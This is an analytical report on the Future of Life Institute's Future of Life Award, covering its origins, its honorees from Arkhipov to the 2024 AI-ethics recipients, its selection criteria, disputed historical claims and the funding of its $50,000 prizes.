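# The Future of Life Award: origins, purpose, selection and funding

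## What the award is and why it was created

The Future of Life Award is a prize for people who helped prevent or reduce a catastrophe and got little recognition for it at the time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, created the award in 2017. FLI has since given it eight times, to 24 people, and pays $50,000 to each honoree, or to their family if they have died.

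Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who has been a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May of that year, with a launch event at MIT. The same five still make up the board, according to FLI's *Our people*, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. Volunteers ran the organisation at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. It now has more than 20 full-time staff, according to FLI's *About us*, and its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster and towards uses that benefit life. It is most concerned about AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and much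 of its work deals with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly funded AI research. It spent about $2 million that year, most of it on 37 research teams working on keeping AI beneficial, according to its annual report, *Making a Difference*. The Future of Life Award was something of a departure, as it first honoured a late Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov. Tegmark presented it to Arkhipov's daughter and grandson in London on 27 October 2017. Exactly 55 years earlier, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Arkhipov had refused his consent to the launch of a nuclear weapon from a Soviet submarine. Kumar (2018), in *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, traced the award to a question FLI had asked itself about him: how can later generations repay someone who very probably prevented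 a global catastrophe? By this account, FLI wanted to thank Arkhipov and created the award to do so.

### The awards so far

The reasons below are shortened from the Future of Life Institute's own list in *Future of Life Award*, its main page on the prize.

| Year | Honorees | FLI's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Averting nuclear war by overriding a Soviet early-warning system |
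| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Contributing to the eradication of smallpox |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer, through work that led to the Montreal Protocol |
| 2022 | Jeannie Peterson, Paul Crutzen, John Birks, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Alan Robock | Developing and popularising the science of nuclear winter, the long cold that would follow a nuclear war |
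| 2023 | Nicholas Meyer, Edward Hume, Brandon Stoddard, Walter F. Parkes, Lawrence Lasker | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through the films *The Day After* and *WarGames* |
| 2024 | James H. Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety |

Four of the eight awards, with 15 of the 24 recipients, concerned nuclear war. The first three awards went to one person each, and every award since has gone to a group.

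The most recent award was for 2024, and FLI's list of awards still ended there in August 2026. *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), FLI's year-end newsletter, does not mention an award, and neither do the headlines in FLI's newsletter archive from February to November 2026. The recent projects on FLI's home page at the start of December 2026 did not include a new award either. This looks like a break in the pattern, because FLI's *2024 in Review* (2024) still said that the institute presented the award "every year". The award may only be dormant, since FLI's award pages still invite nominations. Its date has varied between April and December, and the 2024 honorees received theirs on 8 December, according to the press release in FLI's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), so a 2026 award could yet come.

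In 2026, FLI and the Federation of American Scientists presented the AI Impact Awards, which are separate from the Future of Life Award and recognize people for current work on AI. Recipients included Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led advocacy group Encode.

### The reasons FLI has given

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has explained the award piecemeal, in announcements, newsletters and an annual report. The first reason it gave was gratitude. In FLI's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017), which announced the first award, Tegmark said that FLI was thanking Arkhipov in a way he would have appreciated, "by supporting his loved ones". FLI's nomination page, *Future Of Life Award*, gives the purpose as repaying humble people who did a great deal for the future of life and got no recognition at the time. It adds that Arkhipov and Petrov both died in relative anonymity, and that the world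 knows of them only because a few journalists dug out their stories. FLI wants to spare others that fate, so searching for unknown people is part of thanking them.

Gratitude is the reason least open to doubt, because it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. If Arkhipov did what FLI credits him with, thanking his family was good even if nobody else ever heard about it.

Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI February 2021 Newsletter*, wrote that FLI also hoped to help good norms of behaviour develop by raising the profile of "individuals worth emulating". Members of FLI's team have drawn different lessons from these role models. Richard Mallah's comment on the Future of Life Institute's main award page applies to people whose jobs put them in a position to prevent a disaster. He wrote that saving the world often comes from "doing the right thing when you're in the right job". Emilia Javorsky, who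 now directs FLI's Futures programme, addressed everyone else, writing on the same page that people feel powerless partly because nobody tells them about the individuals who quietly changed things.

FLI also wants people to talk about existential risk, an aim it gave in the 2017 announcement and Gilgallon repeated four years later. A near miss involving a named person is easier to follow than an estimate of probability, and FLI has used its honorees' stories to comment on current events. When it honoured Petrov in New York in September 2018, politicians at the nearby UN General Assembly were discussing North Korea's small nuclear arsenal. FLI used its announcement to argue that the thousands of American and Russian weapons were the greater threat.

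Tegmark gave a more political reason for the award in his message for the Future of Life Institute's 2017 annual report. He described a new nuclear arms race between the United States, Russia and North Korea, and welcomed the stigma that the new UN treaty banning nuclear weapons was helping to attach to it. He wrote that the institute had worked to strengthen that stigma by giving the UN an open letter from thousands of scientists and by honouring "the man who prevented WWIII in 1962 with a well-publicized award". The October 2017 announcement does not mention the treaty or the arms race.

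This means that publicity was part of the award's purpose from the beginning, though the gratitude may still be sincere. It also helps to explain some later choices. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the nuclear-winter award in 2022, while governments were reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. In 2024, when FLI was working mainly on AI policy, it looked for candidates in computer ethics and AI safety. The award appears in FLI's *2024 Annual Report* in the chapter on the Futures programme, under the heading "Power of storytelling for social change".

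### Whether honouring past acts makes future ones likelier

In the Future of Life Institute's 2017 announcement, Tallinn said that this century will probably bring technologies even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and so "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". Whether an award can help to produce such people depends on what kind of prize it is.

The Future of Life Award is a retrospective prize, given long after the deed it rewards, so it can affect the future only through other people who hear about it. With grants and inducement prizes, the money can be part of the reason the work exists. A grant pays for work before it is done. For its AI grants, FLI chooses among projects that researchers propose and funds the research. With an inducement prize, the sponsor sets a problem and a reward in advance and pays whoever succeeds, as the British Parliament did in 1714 when it offered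 money for a way to find longitude at sea. FLI has run contests on roughly this plan. In 2025 it received over 300 entries and gave more than $100,000 to creative works based on Aguirre's essay "Keep the Future Human", as the institute reported that December.

The right people first have to hear about the award. The next person in Arkhipov's position may be an officer on a night shift in a country where few people have heard of FLI or its videos. Arkhipov himself was little known in 2017, which FLI called sobering in its annual report.

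Hearing about the award must then change what somebody does. The prospect of receiving it is too remote to have much effect. Arkhipov's family received it 55 years after he acted, Petrov's family 35 years after he did, and Meselson 47 years after the treaty he had campaigned for. With only 24 honorees in eight years, nobody can plan on becoming one. The first two honorees do not seem to have been motivated by recognition either. Arkhipov's daughter said that he "always thought that he did what he had to do", and Petrov used to say that he had only been doing his job. Petrov had minutes to decide whether five incoming missiles were real, and it is hard to believe that anyone in that position would be thinking about a prize.

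Petrov's story could matter as an example, though. He doubted the alarm partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the satellite's false alarm, even though the satellite had seemed to be working properly. The story teaches officers that a warning system can pass its checks and still report an attack that is not happening. Remembering this during an alert might change an officer's decision. This makes the role-model argument plausible, with the $50,000 mattering mainly for the attention it attracts.

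Copying the honorees must also be a good idea, which is hard to judge because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses among acts whose results it already knows. Petrov told his commanders that the alarm was false before he could be sure, and he turned out to be right. On its nomination page, FLI praises both him and Arkhipov for "trusting their gut instincts", but people who follow that example will do only as well as their own instincts allow. When a prize rewards judgements that turned out well, it is hard to tell good judgement from good luck, and people who know only the story may copy the wrong part of it.

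If the award changes anyone's conduct, it probably influences career decisions more often than decisions in a crisis. Scientists and campaigners choose their subjects over years, and recognition is an ordinary part of what they work for. A prize in a neglected field might persuade a younger researcher that the field is respectable. Friedman, who founded the study of how to build human values into technology design, made a similar point when she received the 2024 award. She said in the Future of Life Institute's press release that the recognition "legitimates and celebrates" a commitment to designing technology for human flourishing.

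FLI cites no research for any of this in its statements about the award. It reports press coverage and video views, which help show whether people heard the stories but not whether anyone acted differently afterwards. Better evidence would be hard to get. Studies of scientific prizes, or of role models in education, could help show whether the award affects career decisions, but they would reveal little about how a submarine officer would act under attack. Such crises are too rare to compare officers who knew of Arkhipov with officers who did not. Gilgallon described the effect on norms as a hope, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

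### Luck and heroes

Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), winner of the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, questioned the reliance on heroes. In a statement published in the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018), she praised Petrov for choosing the human race at a moment when no person should have had to choose. But 35 years later, she said, nine states still held 15,000 nuclear weapons, and "We cannot continue relying on luck and heroes to safeguard humanity." Her remedy was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the UN ban that Tegmark had welcomed.

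Her point can be taken further. Stories in which one brave man saves everybody may make the system that endangered them look tolerable, because that system survived.

The best reply is that FLI has backed both heroes and treaties. It supported the same ban that Fihn did, gathering the signatures of more than 3,700 scientists and showing a video to the delegates. FLI reported that 122 states voted for the treaty in July 2017, with one against and one abstaining. Several later honorees are also the kind of people Fihn was asking for. Meselson campaigned for a convention that 183 countries had ratified by 2021, according to Gilgallon, who also credits Zhdanov with persuading the World Health Organization to launch and fund a global programme against smallpox. The three honorees of 2021 contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Treaties and eradication programmes make later heroics less necessary,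 and the people who fight for them often get little thanks. Fihn saw no conflict between honouring Petrov and changing the system, and ended by saying that we honour him by eliminating the weapons.

That answers the objection for the award as a whole, but less well for its first two years, when both honorees were officers who had stopped a launch or a false report. Tallinn's point still applies to them, because as long as the weapons exist, someone will hold a post like Petrov's, and it should be someone like him.

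Fihn's argument limits how much the role-model effect could achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that calm judgment prevents war in nine nuclear crises out of ten. The chance of getting through ten such crises is then about 35%. If better role models raised the figure to 95% for each crisis, the chance of surviving all ten would rise to about 60%, a large gain that would still leave about a 40% chance of war. Tegmark seems to accept this. In the annual report where he listed the award among FLI's efforts against the arms race, he also described the present nuclear system as one in which war comes through miscalculation, error or terror "if we merely wait long enough".

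## Who qualifies and how recipients are chosen

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes who can win the award in a sentence or two rather than in formal rules, and the description has changed. In 2017 FLI announced that the award was for people who take "exceptional measures to safeguard the collective future of humanity", and it repeated those words when it honored Petrov a year later. Under that wording, a candidate did not have to be obscure, and somebody who made a great effort and failed could have qualified.

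FLI included both conditions in its call for nominations after the 2019 award, asking for people who had helped make today "dramatically better than it may otherwise have been" without getting much recognition "at the time". The nomination form refers to helping to save thousands or millions of lives, a lower bar than safeguarding humanity. In the 2021 call, Gilgallon asked for people "overlooked by history" and gave examples such as someone who set an important legal precedent or alerted the world to a looming crisis. By 2024 FLI was honouring people who had "not been sufficiently recognized", although its main award page still includes the phrase "at the time of their achievements".

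A candidate must have made the world much better and gone unrecognised. Some of the best-known honorees do not clearly meet both criteria.

### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

In its 2017 announcement, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Arkhipov "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" by using a power of veto. The setting is well documented. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a brigade of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know. He sailed in B-59, whose captain was Valentin Savitsky. By 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59 and dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Its batteries were low, its engine rooms had reached 60°C or more, and men were fainting.

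Accounts of what happened next come from participants' memories, made public decades later, and they disagree. The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on board. He said that Savitsky, while still under water, decided that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but changed his mind and surfaced after talking to Arkhipov. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, a study of the four submarines' voyage, noted that this story rested on Orlov's reminiscences and warned that both books he was reviewing contained far-fetched elements. One of them, by a Russian journalist, was based on interviews with the submariners. In its account, as Isachenkov summarized it in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, the captain "controlled his anger", which gives Savitsky some of the credit.

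In the second version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a George Washington University research group that publishes declassified documents, based this account largely on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. American planes flew low over B-59 with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

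Peace News, following the historian Serhii Plokhy, reported a variant of this version in which Savitsky got down to the control room and had the torpedo aimed at the destroyer USS Cony before Arkhipov shouted to him to stop. Arkhipov had just seen the Cony's signaller flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Peace News also suggested that both stories could be true, with Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared once under water and again on the surface. That is possible, but neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the conning tower, nor did the two other officers who later described it.

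Arkhipov did see it, but he said very little about his own part. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, he asked why the submarine had not used its weapons. He answered that the searchlights had blinded the captain, who could not give orders until his sight came back, and by then it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov did not mention his own role. He was angry with the newspaper that had first published the story, so he had reasons to play it down, and the National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo.

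Arkhipov's "power of veto" is also doubtful. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes, said in a 2022 press report posted by the Archive that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch order. But Drent, citing the Russian book, wrote that only the Soviet defence minister could authorise the use of nuclear torpedoes, while the National Security Archive (2012) described oral instructions to the captains to use them if an American attack holed the hull. Under either rule, Arkhipov's influence may have come from his seniority and calm rather than a formal veto.

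Nobody can know whether a launch would have led to a general nuclear war. The torpedo would almost certainly have destroyed any ship it hit and damaged the rest of the American group, according to the extract from Plokhy's book in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021). Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that a chain of unintended events at sea could have brought on a global war. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said that Arkhipov had "saved the world". Twenty years later the Archive said more carefully that Arkhipov "helped" Savitsky avoid a potentially catastrophic decision. The later wording seems about right, and "single-handedly" goes too far, because in the fuller accounts a signalman stuck on a stairway and an apology from the Cony also helped.

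### Petrov and the chain of command

In Petrov's case, by contrast, there is little dispute about what he did but much more about whether it prevented anything. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds two reasons why he reported the alarm as false: he had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he had no confirmation from radar.

The Future of Life Institute says on its nomination page that Petrov, like Arkhipov, "single-handedly prevented nuclear war". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki that this is unlikely. Petrov monitored data several layers down the chain of command. A launch alert went up automatically to the air defence forces, the general staff and finally the national leadership, and he could neither order nor stop a strike. If the leaders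 had believed the alert, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and they would not have decided to fire until after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig said. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also pointed out that Soviet leaders would have decided whether to strike back.

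Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because he contradicted a computerised warning system that the Soviet military was proud of. Podvig's objection is also about procedure, which frightened people do not always follow. The false alarm came in the autumn of 1983, weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, and that November the Kremlin misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for an attack. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, he would have passed it to leaders who were already expecting the worst.

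The chance that war would have followed was probably small, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths. By that reasoning, Petrov did something of enormous value. But FLI's later criterion is whether a candidate made *today* better, and if no one would have fired anyway, today would be much the same without him. He fits the 2017 wording, about exceptional measures, better.

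### Nuclear winter and the two films

Later awards raise a different problem, because the honorees changed what other people believed. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) describes how this happened with nuclear winter. In 1982 Jeannie Peterson, an editor at the journal *Ambio*, commissioned research on the environmental effects of nuclear war, including a paper by Crutzen and Birks on how soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Turco, Toon, Sagan and two co-authors then introduced the nuclear-winter hypothesis, and a Soviet group that included Stenchikov soon confirmed their predictions with its own model.

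The scientific steps are easier to follow than the political one. FLI says that Reagan and Gorbachev both credited nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, and that the science "helped persuade" them to cut their arsenals. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) said the honorees' efforts had "ultimately convinced" the two leaders to end the race. The earlier claim is much easier to defend. A leader's tribute to the science is evidence that he knew about it and found it worth citing, but it can't show that he would have acted differently without it. Both men also had economic, military and domestic reasons to want fewer weapons.

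The case for *The Day After* and *WarGames* is weaker still. The Future of Life Institute calls both films "profoundly impactful" in reducing the nuclear threat, and titled its video about them "How two films saved the world from nuclear war". Korducki describes *The Day After*, which imagined the aftermath of a nuclear attack on America, as one of the most-watched television broadcasts ever. But the first treaty to abolish a whole class of American and Soviet missiles came four years later, in 1987, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader. The large audience shows that the film could have had an effect, but doesn't show that it prevented a war.

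The word "helped" in FLI's criteria is broad enough to cover all these honorees. It would also cover a great many diplomats, campaigners and officials, so it is of little use to FLI in choosing among them.

### Honorees who were already famous

Several honorees had won major prizes before FLI found them.

| Honoree | Work that FLI honoured | Earlier honours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthew Meselson | Campaign for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Lasker Award, 2004 |
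| William Foege | Smallpox eradication, 1960s and 1970s | Presidential Medal of Freedom, 2012 |
| Susan Solomon | Explaining the ozone hole, 1980s | US National Medal of Science, 1999; Crafoord Prize, 2018 |
| Paul Crutzen | Nuclear winter, 1982 | Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 1995, for work on ozone |
| Carl Sagan | Nuclear winter, 1983 onwards | Pulitzer Prize, 1978, for a book on human intelligence |

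The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Susan Solomon* lists Solomon's two prizes and calls the medal the nation's highest scientific award. She also won a National Academy of Sciences award in January 2021, the same year as her FLI award, according to MIT's *News and Outreach*. *Professor Stenchikov honored with the 2022 Future of Life Award* (Murphy, 2022), his university's announcement, describes Crutzen as a Nobel Prize winner.

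Most of these recipients qualify despite their other honours because the criterion concerns recognition "at the time". Meselson's Lasker Award, which recognised his work against chemical and biological weapons as well as his biology, came 32 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Solomon received her medal more than a decade after her work on the ozone hole, and Crutzen's Nobel was for different research. Foege's case is less clear. He didn't receive his medal until 2012, but he became director of the US Centers for Disease Control in 1977, the year of the last natural case of smallpox, so he already had recognition within his profession.

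Sagan does not fit the criterion that recipients received little recognition at the time. He was probably the best-known scientist in America when he began warning about nuclear winter, three years after his television series *Cosmos*. FLI honoured him partly for popularising the idea, which he could do so well because he was famous. Lasker and Parkes were also recognised at the time by any ordinary standard, since they received an Oscar nomination for the screenplay of *WarGames*, although the nomination was for their writing rather than for any effect on nuclear risk.

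All of them would qualify under the 2024 wording, but so would almost anyone who helped save millions of lives, since one can always argue that such a person deserves more credit. A better defence of the group awards is that a famous recipient draws attention to the others who share the award. Few people who have heard of Sagan have heard of Peterson, and Foege shared his award with Zhdanov, a Soviet health official whom most Western readers would not know.

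The first two honorees, Arkhipov and Petrov, best fit the word "unsung" because they acted in secret and the public learned what they had done only many years later. Both had still received public attention before FLI honored them. PBS broadcast films on the submarine crisis in 2012, and National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* covered Arkhipov in 2016, the year before FLI's first award. Petrov received Germany's Dresden Prize in 2013.

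### Nominations

Anyone can nominate a candidate through an online form, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now asks nominators to register first. They must explain in up to 2,000 words how the person saved lives or improved the world, with links and documents as evidence. People may nominate as many candidates as they like, but FLI says it will consider only high-quality nominations.

FLI offers $3,000 to anyone whose nominee wins, as an incentive to suggest candidates for an award that honors past work. It also invites researchers to apply for grants to investigate a candidate. People with nobody to suggest can share the nominations page instead. If that leads directly to a winning nomination, FLI promises to credit them on the page, but it doesn't pay them.

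These incentives make sense given the kind of person FLI says it wants to honor. Evidence about an obscure Soviet officer may be in an archive or a family's papers and take time to find, whereas a nominator can research a scientist with a national medal using little more than an encyclopedia.

It is unclear whether the incentives have worked. FLI did not name a nominator in its announcements of the 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2024 awards or on its main award page. It also does not say on that page whether it has ever paid the $3,000 or funded research into a candidate. Winning nominators may have preferred privacy, or FLI's own staff may have found most of the honorees.

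### Who decides

FLI tells the public little about how it decides, beyond writing "if we decide to give the award to your nominee" on the nomination page. Its award pages list no jury or shortlist. FLI does not say how many nominations it receives, whether outside experts check the historical claims, or what happens when a candidate has worked with someone at FLI.

The institute is more open about selection when it funds research. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that an external panel of 25 academics chose nine people from almost 100 applicants for its 2022 fellowships in AI safety. For a later programme on the effects of nuclear war, Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear War Research* lists the criteria for judging proposals and provides for confidential review by outside experts. A private prize doesn't need all of these procedures, and secrecy about candidates is normal.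 The Nobel committees keep nominations closed for 50 years, although they do publish their members' names.

Outside review might have helped with the historical claims. A specialist on Soviet forces, for example, would probably have questioned the word "single-handedly". FLI also left some choices unexplained. The main nuclear-winter paper of 1983 had five authors, but FLI did not explain in its announcement why it honoured Turco, Toon and Sagan and not Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack.

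In 2024 the Future of Life Institute started from a theme, saying that it had "sought candidates" who represented the best scholarship and practical application of computer ethics and AI safety. It presented the three winners as covering different parts of that field, with Moor supplying the philosophical framework, Friedman bringing ethics into the design process, and Omohundro addressing the technical risks. Any of them could still have come from an open nomination that fit the theme.

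Choosing the theme first also made the first test harder to meet. Eradicating smallpox ended a disease that was killing people, whereas the catastrophes that AI safety researchers worry about lie mostly in the future. Javorsky argued that the 2024 honorees gave scientists, policymakers and the public the vocabulary and frameworks to keep up with the technology. That may prove very valuable, but it is a different sort of achievement from the earlier ones, and it is in the field where FLI itself is most active.

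### Ties between FLI and its honorees

Omohundro, one of the 2024 honorees, had worked with Tegmark, the chair of FLI's board. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, argues that people can control very powerful AI only by building systems whose safety they can prove mathematically. FLI did not mention the paper in its press release about the award. Omohundro's reputation doesn't depend on it. His best-known work, from 2008, is on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to develop whatever their goals, and many people would consider him a pioneer of AI safety.

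FLI has also funded honorees' research. It recommended that a project led by Robock receive $500,000, ten times his prize money, according to its *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security*. Solomon's project was to receive $283,857, according to FLI's *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war*. Both grants came from the nuclear-war programme, which FLI launched the month after the 2022 award and described as building on that award.

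The grants are weak evidence of favouritism. They came after the awards, so they cannot have been the reason for them, and FLI had promised outside review. Few scientists study the climate effects of nuclear war, so any funder in the field would soon find the same people. Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* (2020) records a $3 million grant for Robock and Toon's research more than two years before FLI honoured them. Still, FLI had just called these applicants heroes, which probably helped their applications.

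Omohundro's case is more awkward because the connection came before the award. Many prize committees would ask a member who had co-written a paper with a candidate to step aside. FLI has not said in its award announcements whether Tegmark took part in the decision.

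## The prize money and who pays it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states on its main award page that each winner, in every year, receives $50,000 funded by Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders and directors. The amount is probably right for nearly all the winners, but the credit to Tallinn is harder to reconcile with FLI's accounts.

### The sum for each honoree

FLI pays $50,000 to each winner, including each person named in the group awards it has made since 2020. Many other prize-givers split one sum among joint winners. A Nobel Prize, for example, is worth about 20 times as much as FLI's, but joint laureates divide it.

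FLI reported in its *2017 Annual Report* that Tegmark had presented Arkhipov's family with $50,000, and it gave the same figure for Petrov in its *2018 Annual Report*. The figure for Meselson, the only honoree of 2019, rests on the general statement. FLI announced in *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) that Foege and Zhdanov would "share the $100,000" award, or $50,000 each if split equally. The next year, Kelsey Piper put the prize at $50,000 per recipient in a Vox article that MIT News picked up.

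FLI's 2021 Form 990, the public return that US tax-exempt organisations file each year, supports her figure. According to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, a web profile drawn from these returns, FLI gave $103,000 to individuals in the United States that year and $50,000 to foreign organisations or individuals. Two $50,000 prizes for Solomon and Andersen, who are American, and one for Farman, who was British, would leave exactly $3,000, the amount FLI promises to a successful nominator. The profile does not name the recipients, but this close match is the best sign so far that FLI has paid a nominator's prize.

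The 2022 award is the most important test of whether each honoree receives the full $50,000, because paying all eight in full would have cost $400,000. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), FLI put 11% of its $4.4 million in spending, or about $484,000, under "awards and prizes". It also ran a contest that year with $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a hopeful future with advanced AI. Eight full prizes plus the contest would total $500,000, which also rounds to 11% of spending. If the eight had split a single $50,000, the total would have been only about 3%.

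FLI reported $9,449,231 in grants on its 2023 tax return, according to Siviq, another site that republishes such returns. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for that year list $9,199,231 in grants to charitable organisations. The $250,000 difference should consist of payments to individuals, and it equals the value of five prizes.

Moor, Friedman and Omohundro all worked in the United States, so three full prizes should have added $150,000 to FLI's grants to individuals there in 2024, but Siviq gives only $125,000. The missing money does not seem to have gone to a charity or university on an honoree's behalf, because the grants to American organisations on the return add up to their stated total without it.

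The audited accounts for 2024 leave a similar gap, of $25,000. FLI recorded $1,185,295 under "contracts and awards", and its tax return lists $990,295 in grant service contracts, which leaves $195,000 for awards. Three full prizes, plus the $70,000 FLI promised that year to the winners of a contest for creative works about superintelligence, should have totalled $220,000. Late payment would not normally explain the gap, even though FLI presented the award on 8 December, because FLI keeps its books on an accrual basis, which normally means recording an expense when the organisation commits to it. An honoree may also have declined part of the money.

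FLI's reports and accounts therefore support the full $50,000 for 18 of the 24 honorees. For Meselson, Foege and Zhdanov there is only FLI's word, which there is no particular reason to doubt. It is unclear whether the full amount was paid for the three honorees of 2024.

### Payments to families

At least seven of the 24 honorees had died before FLI honoured them, and FLI gives the prize to relatives in such cases. Arkhipov's daughter and grandson received his. Petrov died in 2017, the year before his award, and his daughter Elena collected it. He also had a son, and FLI did not say in its annual report how the family divided the money.

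Zhdanov had died in the 1980s, so two people received the award in his place. FLI's podcast episode *Future of Life Award 2020* lists Victor Zhdanov Jr. and Michael Burkinsky as recipients alongside Foege. FLI's rule of $50,000 per winner suggests that the two shared Zhdanov's half of the $100,000 and Foege received the other half. Farman had also died before his award, according to *Stephen O. Andersen Earns Future of Life Award*, a press release from IGSD, the environmental institute where Andersen worked. The $50,000 that FLI sent abroad in 2021 presumably went to Farman's family or estate.

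FLI's main award page has no rule for choosing among heirs, which can matter when an honoree leaves several, as Sagan did with a widow and five children. Without a rule, FLI can look for whoever was closest to the honoree, which suits a prize that began as a way of thanking Arkhipov through his family. The money probably makes more difference to a Soviet officer's children than to an established scientist or a Hollywood producer.

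### What the award costs FLI

At $50,000 each, prizes for 24 honorees come to $1.2 million. Nominators' prizes would add at most $72,000, the total if FLI had paid one for every honoree. The table compares the full cost of each year's prizes with FLI's total spending, taken from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the institute's tax returns. For 2022, when FLI gave about $373 million in grants to other charities, the table instead uses the $4.4 million that FLI reported for its own activities.

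| Year | Honorees | Cost at $50,000 each | FLI's spending | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1 | $50,000 | $1.95 million | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 1 | $50,000 | $2.99 million | 1.7% |
| 2019 | 1 | $50,000 | $1.28 million | 3.9% |
| 2020 | 2 | $100,000 | $0.47 million | 21.3% |
| 2021 | 3 | $150,000 | $16.07 million | 0.9% |
| 2022 | 8 | $400,000 | $4.4 million | 9.1% |
| 2023 | 5 | $250,000 | $16.32 million | 1.5% |
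| 2024 | 3 | $150,000 | $17.40 million | 0.9% |

If FLI paid the $100,000 for the smallpox award in 2020 from its own accounts, the two prizes made up more than a fifth of its spending that year. FLI held the ceremony in December, so it could have paid in January, but the $153,000 on its 2021 return is too little to include two more full prizes. FLI could afford the prizes either way, since it ended 2020 with $2.4 million in net assets.

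Besides the prizes, FLI pays for ceremonies, videos and staff time. Its 2022 report listed David Nicholson as manager of the Future of Life Award. Its 2024 report listed him as operations associate, and nobody on the staff list had the award in their title.

FLI's budget has grown much faster than the prize. According to FLI's *Finances*, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, a year for which it has announced no award. All the prizes since 2017 add up to 2.6% of that amount, so the cost of the prize money is unlikely to explain the gap since 2024.

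### Tallinn's contribution

FLI's credit to Tallinn is undated and in the present tense, and FLI has updated the page it appears on as it added new awards. The credit therefore does not show whether he paid for the first awards.

The early annual reports do not identify the funder either. In its 2018 report, FLI counted Petrov's $50,000 among its nuclear safety projects. On the next page it thanked Elon Musk for funding AI research and listed Tallinn among several other donors, but it linked none of them to the award. Tallinn may well have paid, but FLI had other money it could have used, including $626,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy between 2017 and 2020. FLI's 2022 report, *2023 Annual Report* (2025) and 2024 report also describe the award without naming a funder.

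The 2022 accounts raise a more specific difficulty. FLI seems to have spent $400,000 on the nuclear-winter prizes, but its *Statements of Financial Position* record only $21,898 in donations for the whole year. FLI says it covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. Tallinn could have given the money earlier as a restricted gift, which FLI could spend only on a purpose he had set. In that case FLI should have had restricted funds on its books at the end of 2021, but Intellispect lists the amount as zero.

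Similarly, in 2024 FLI received $21 million from related organisations but only $86,620 from everyone else, which would not have covered two full prizes. It had carried over no restricted funds from 2023.

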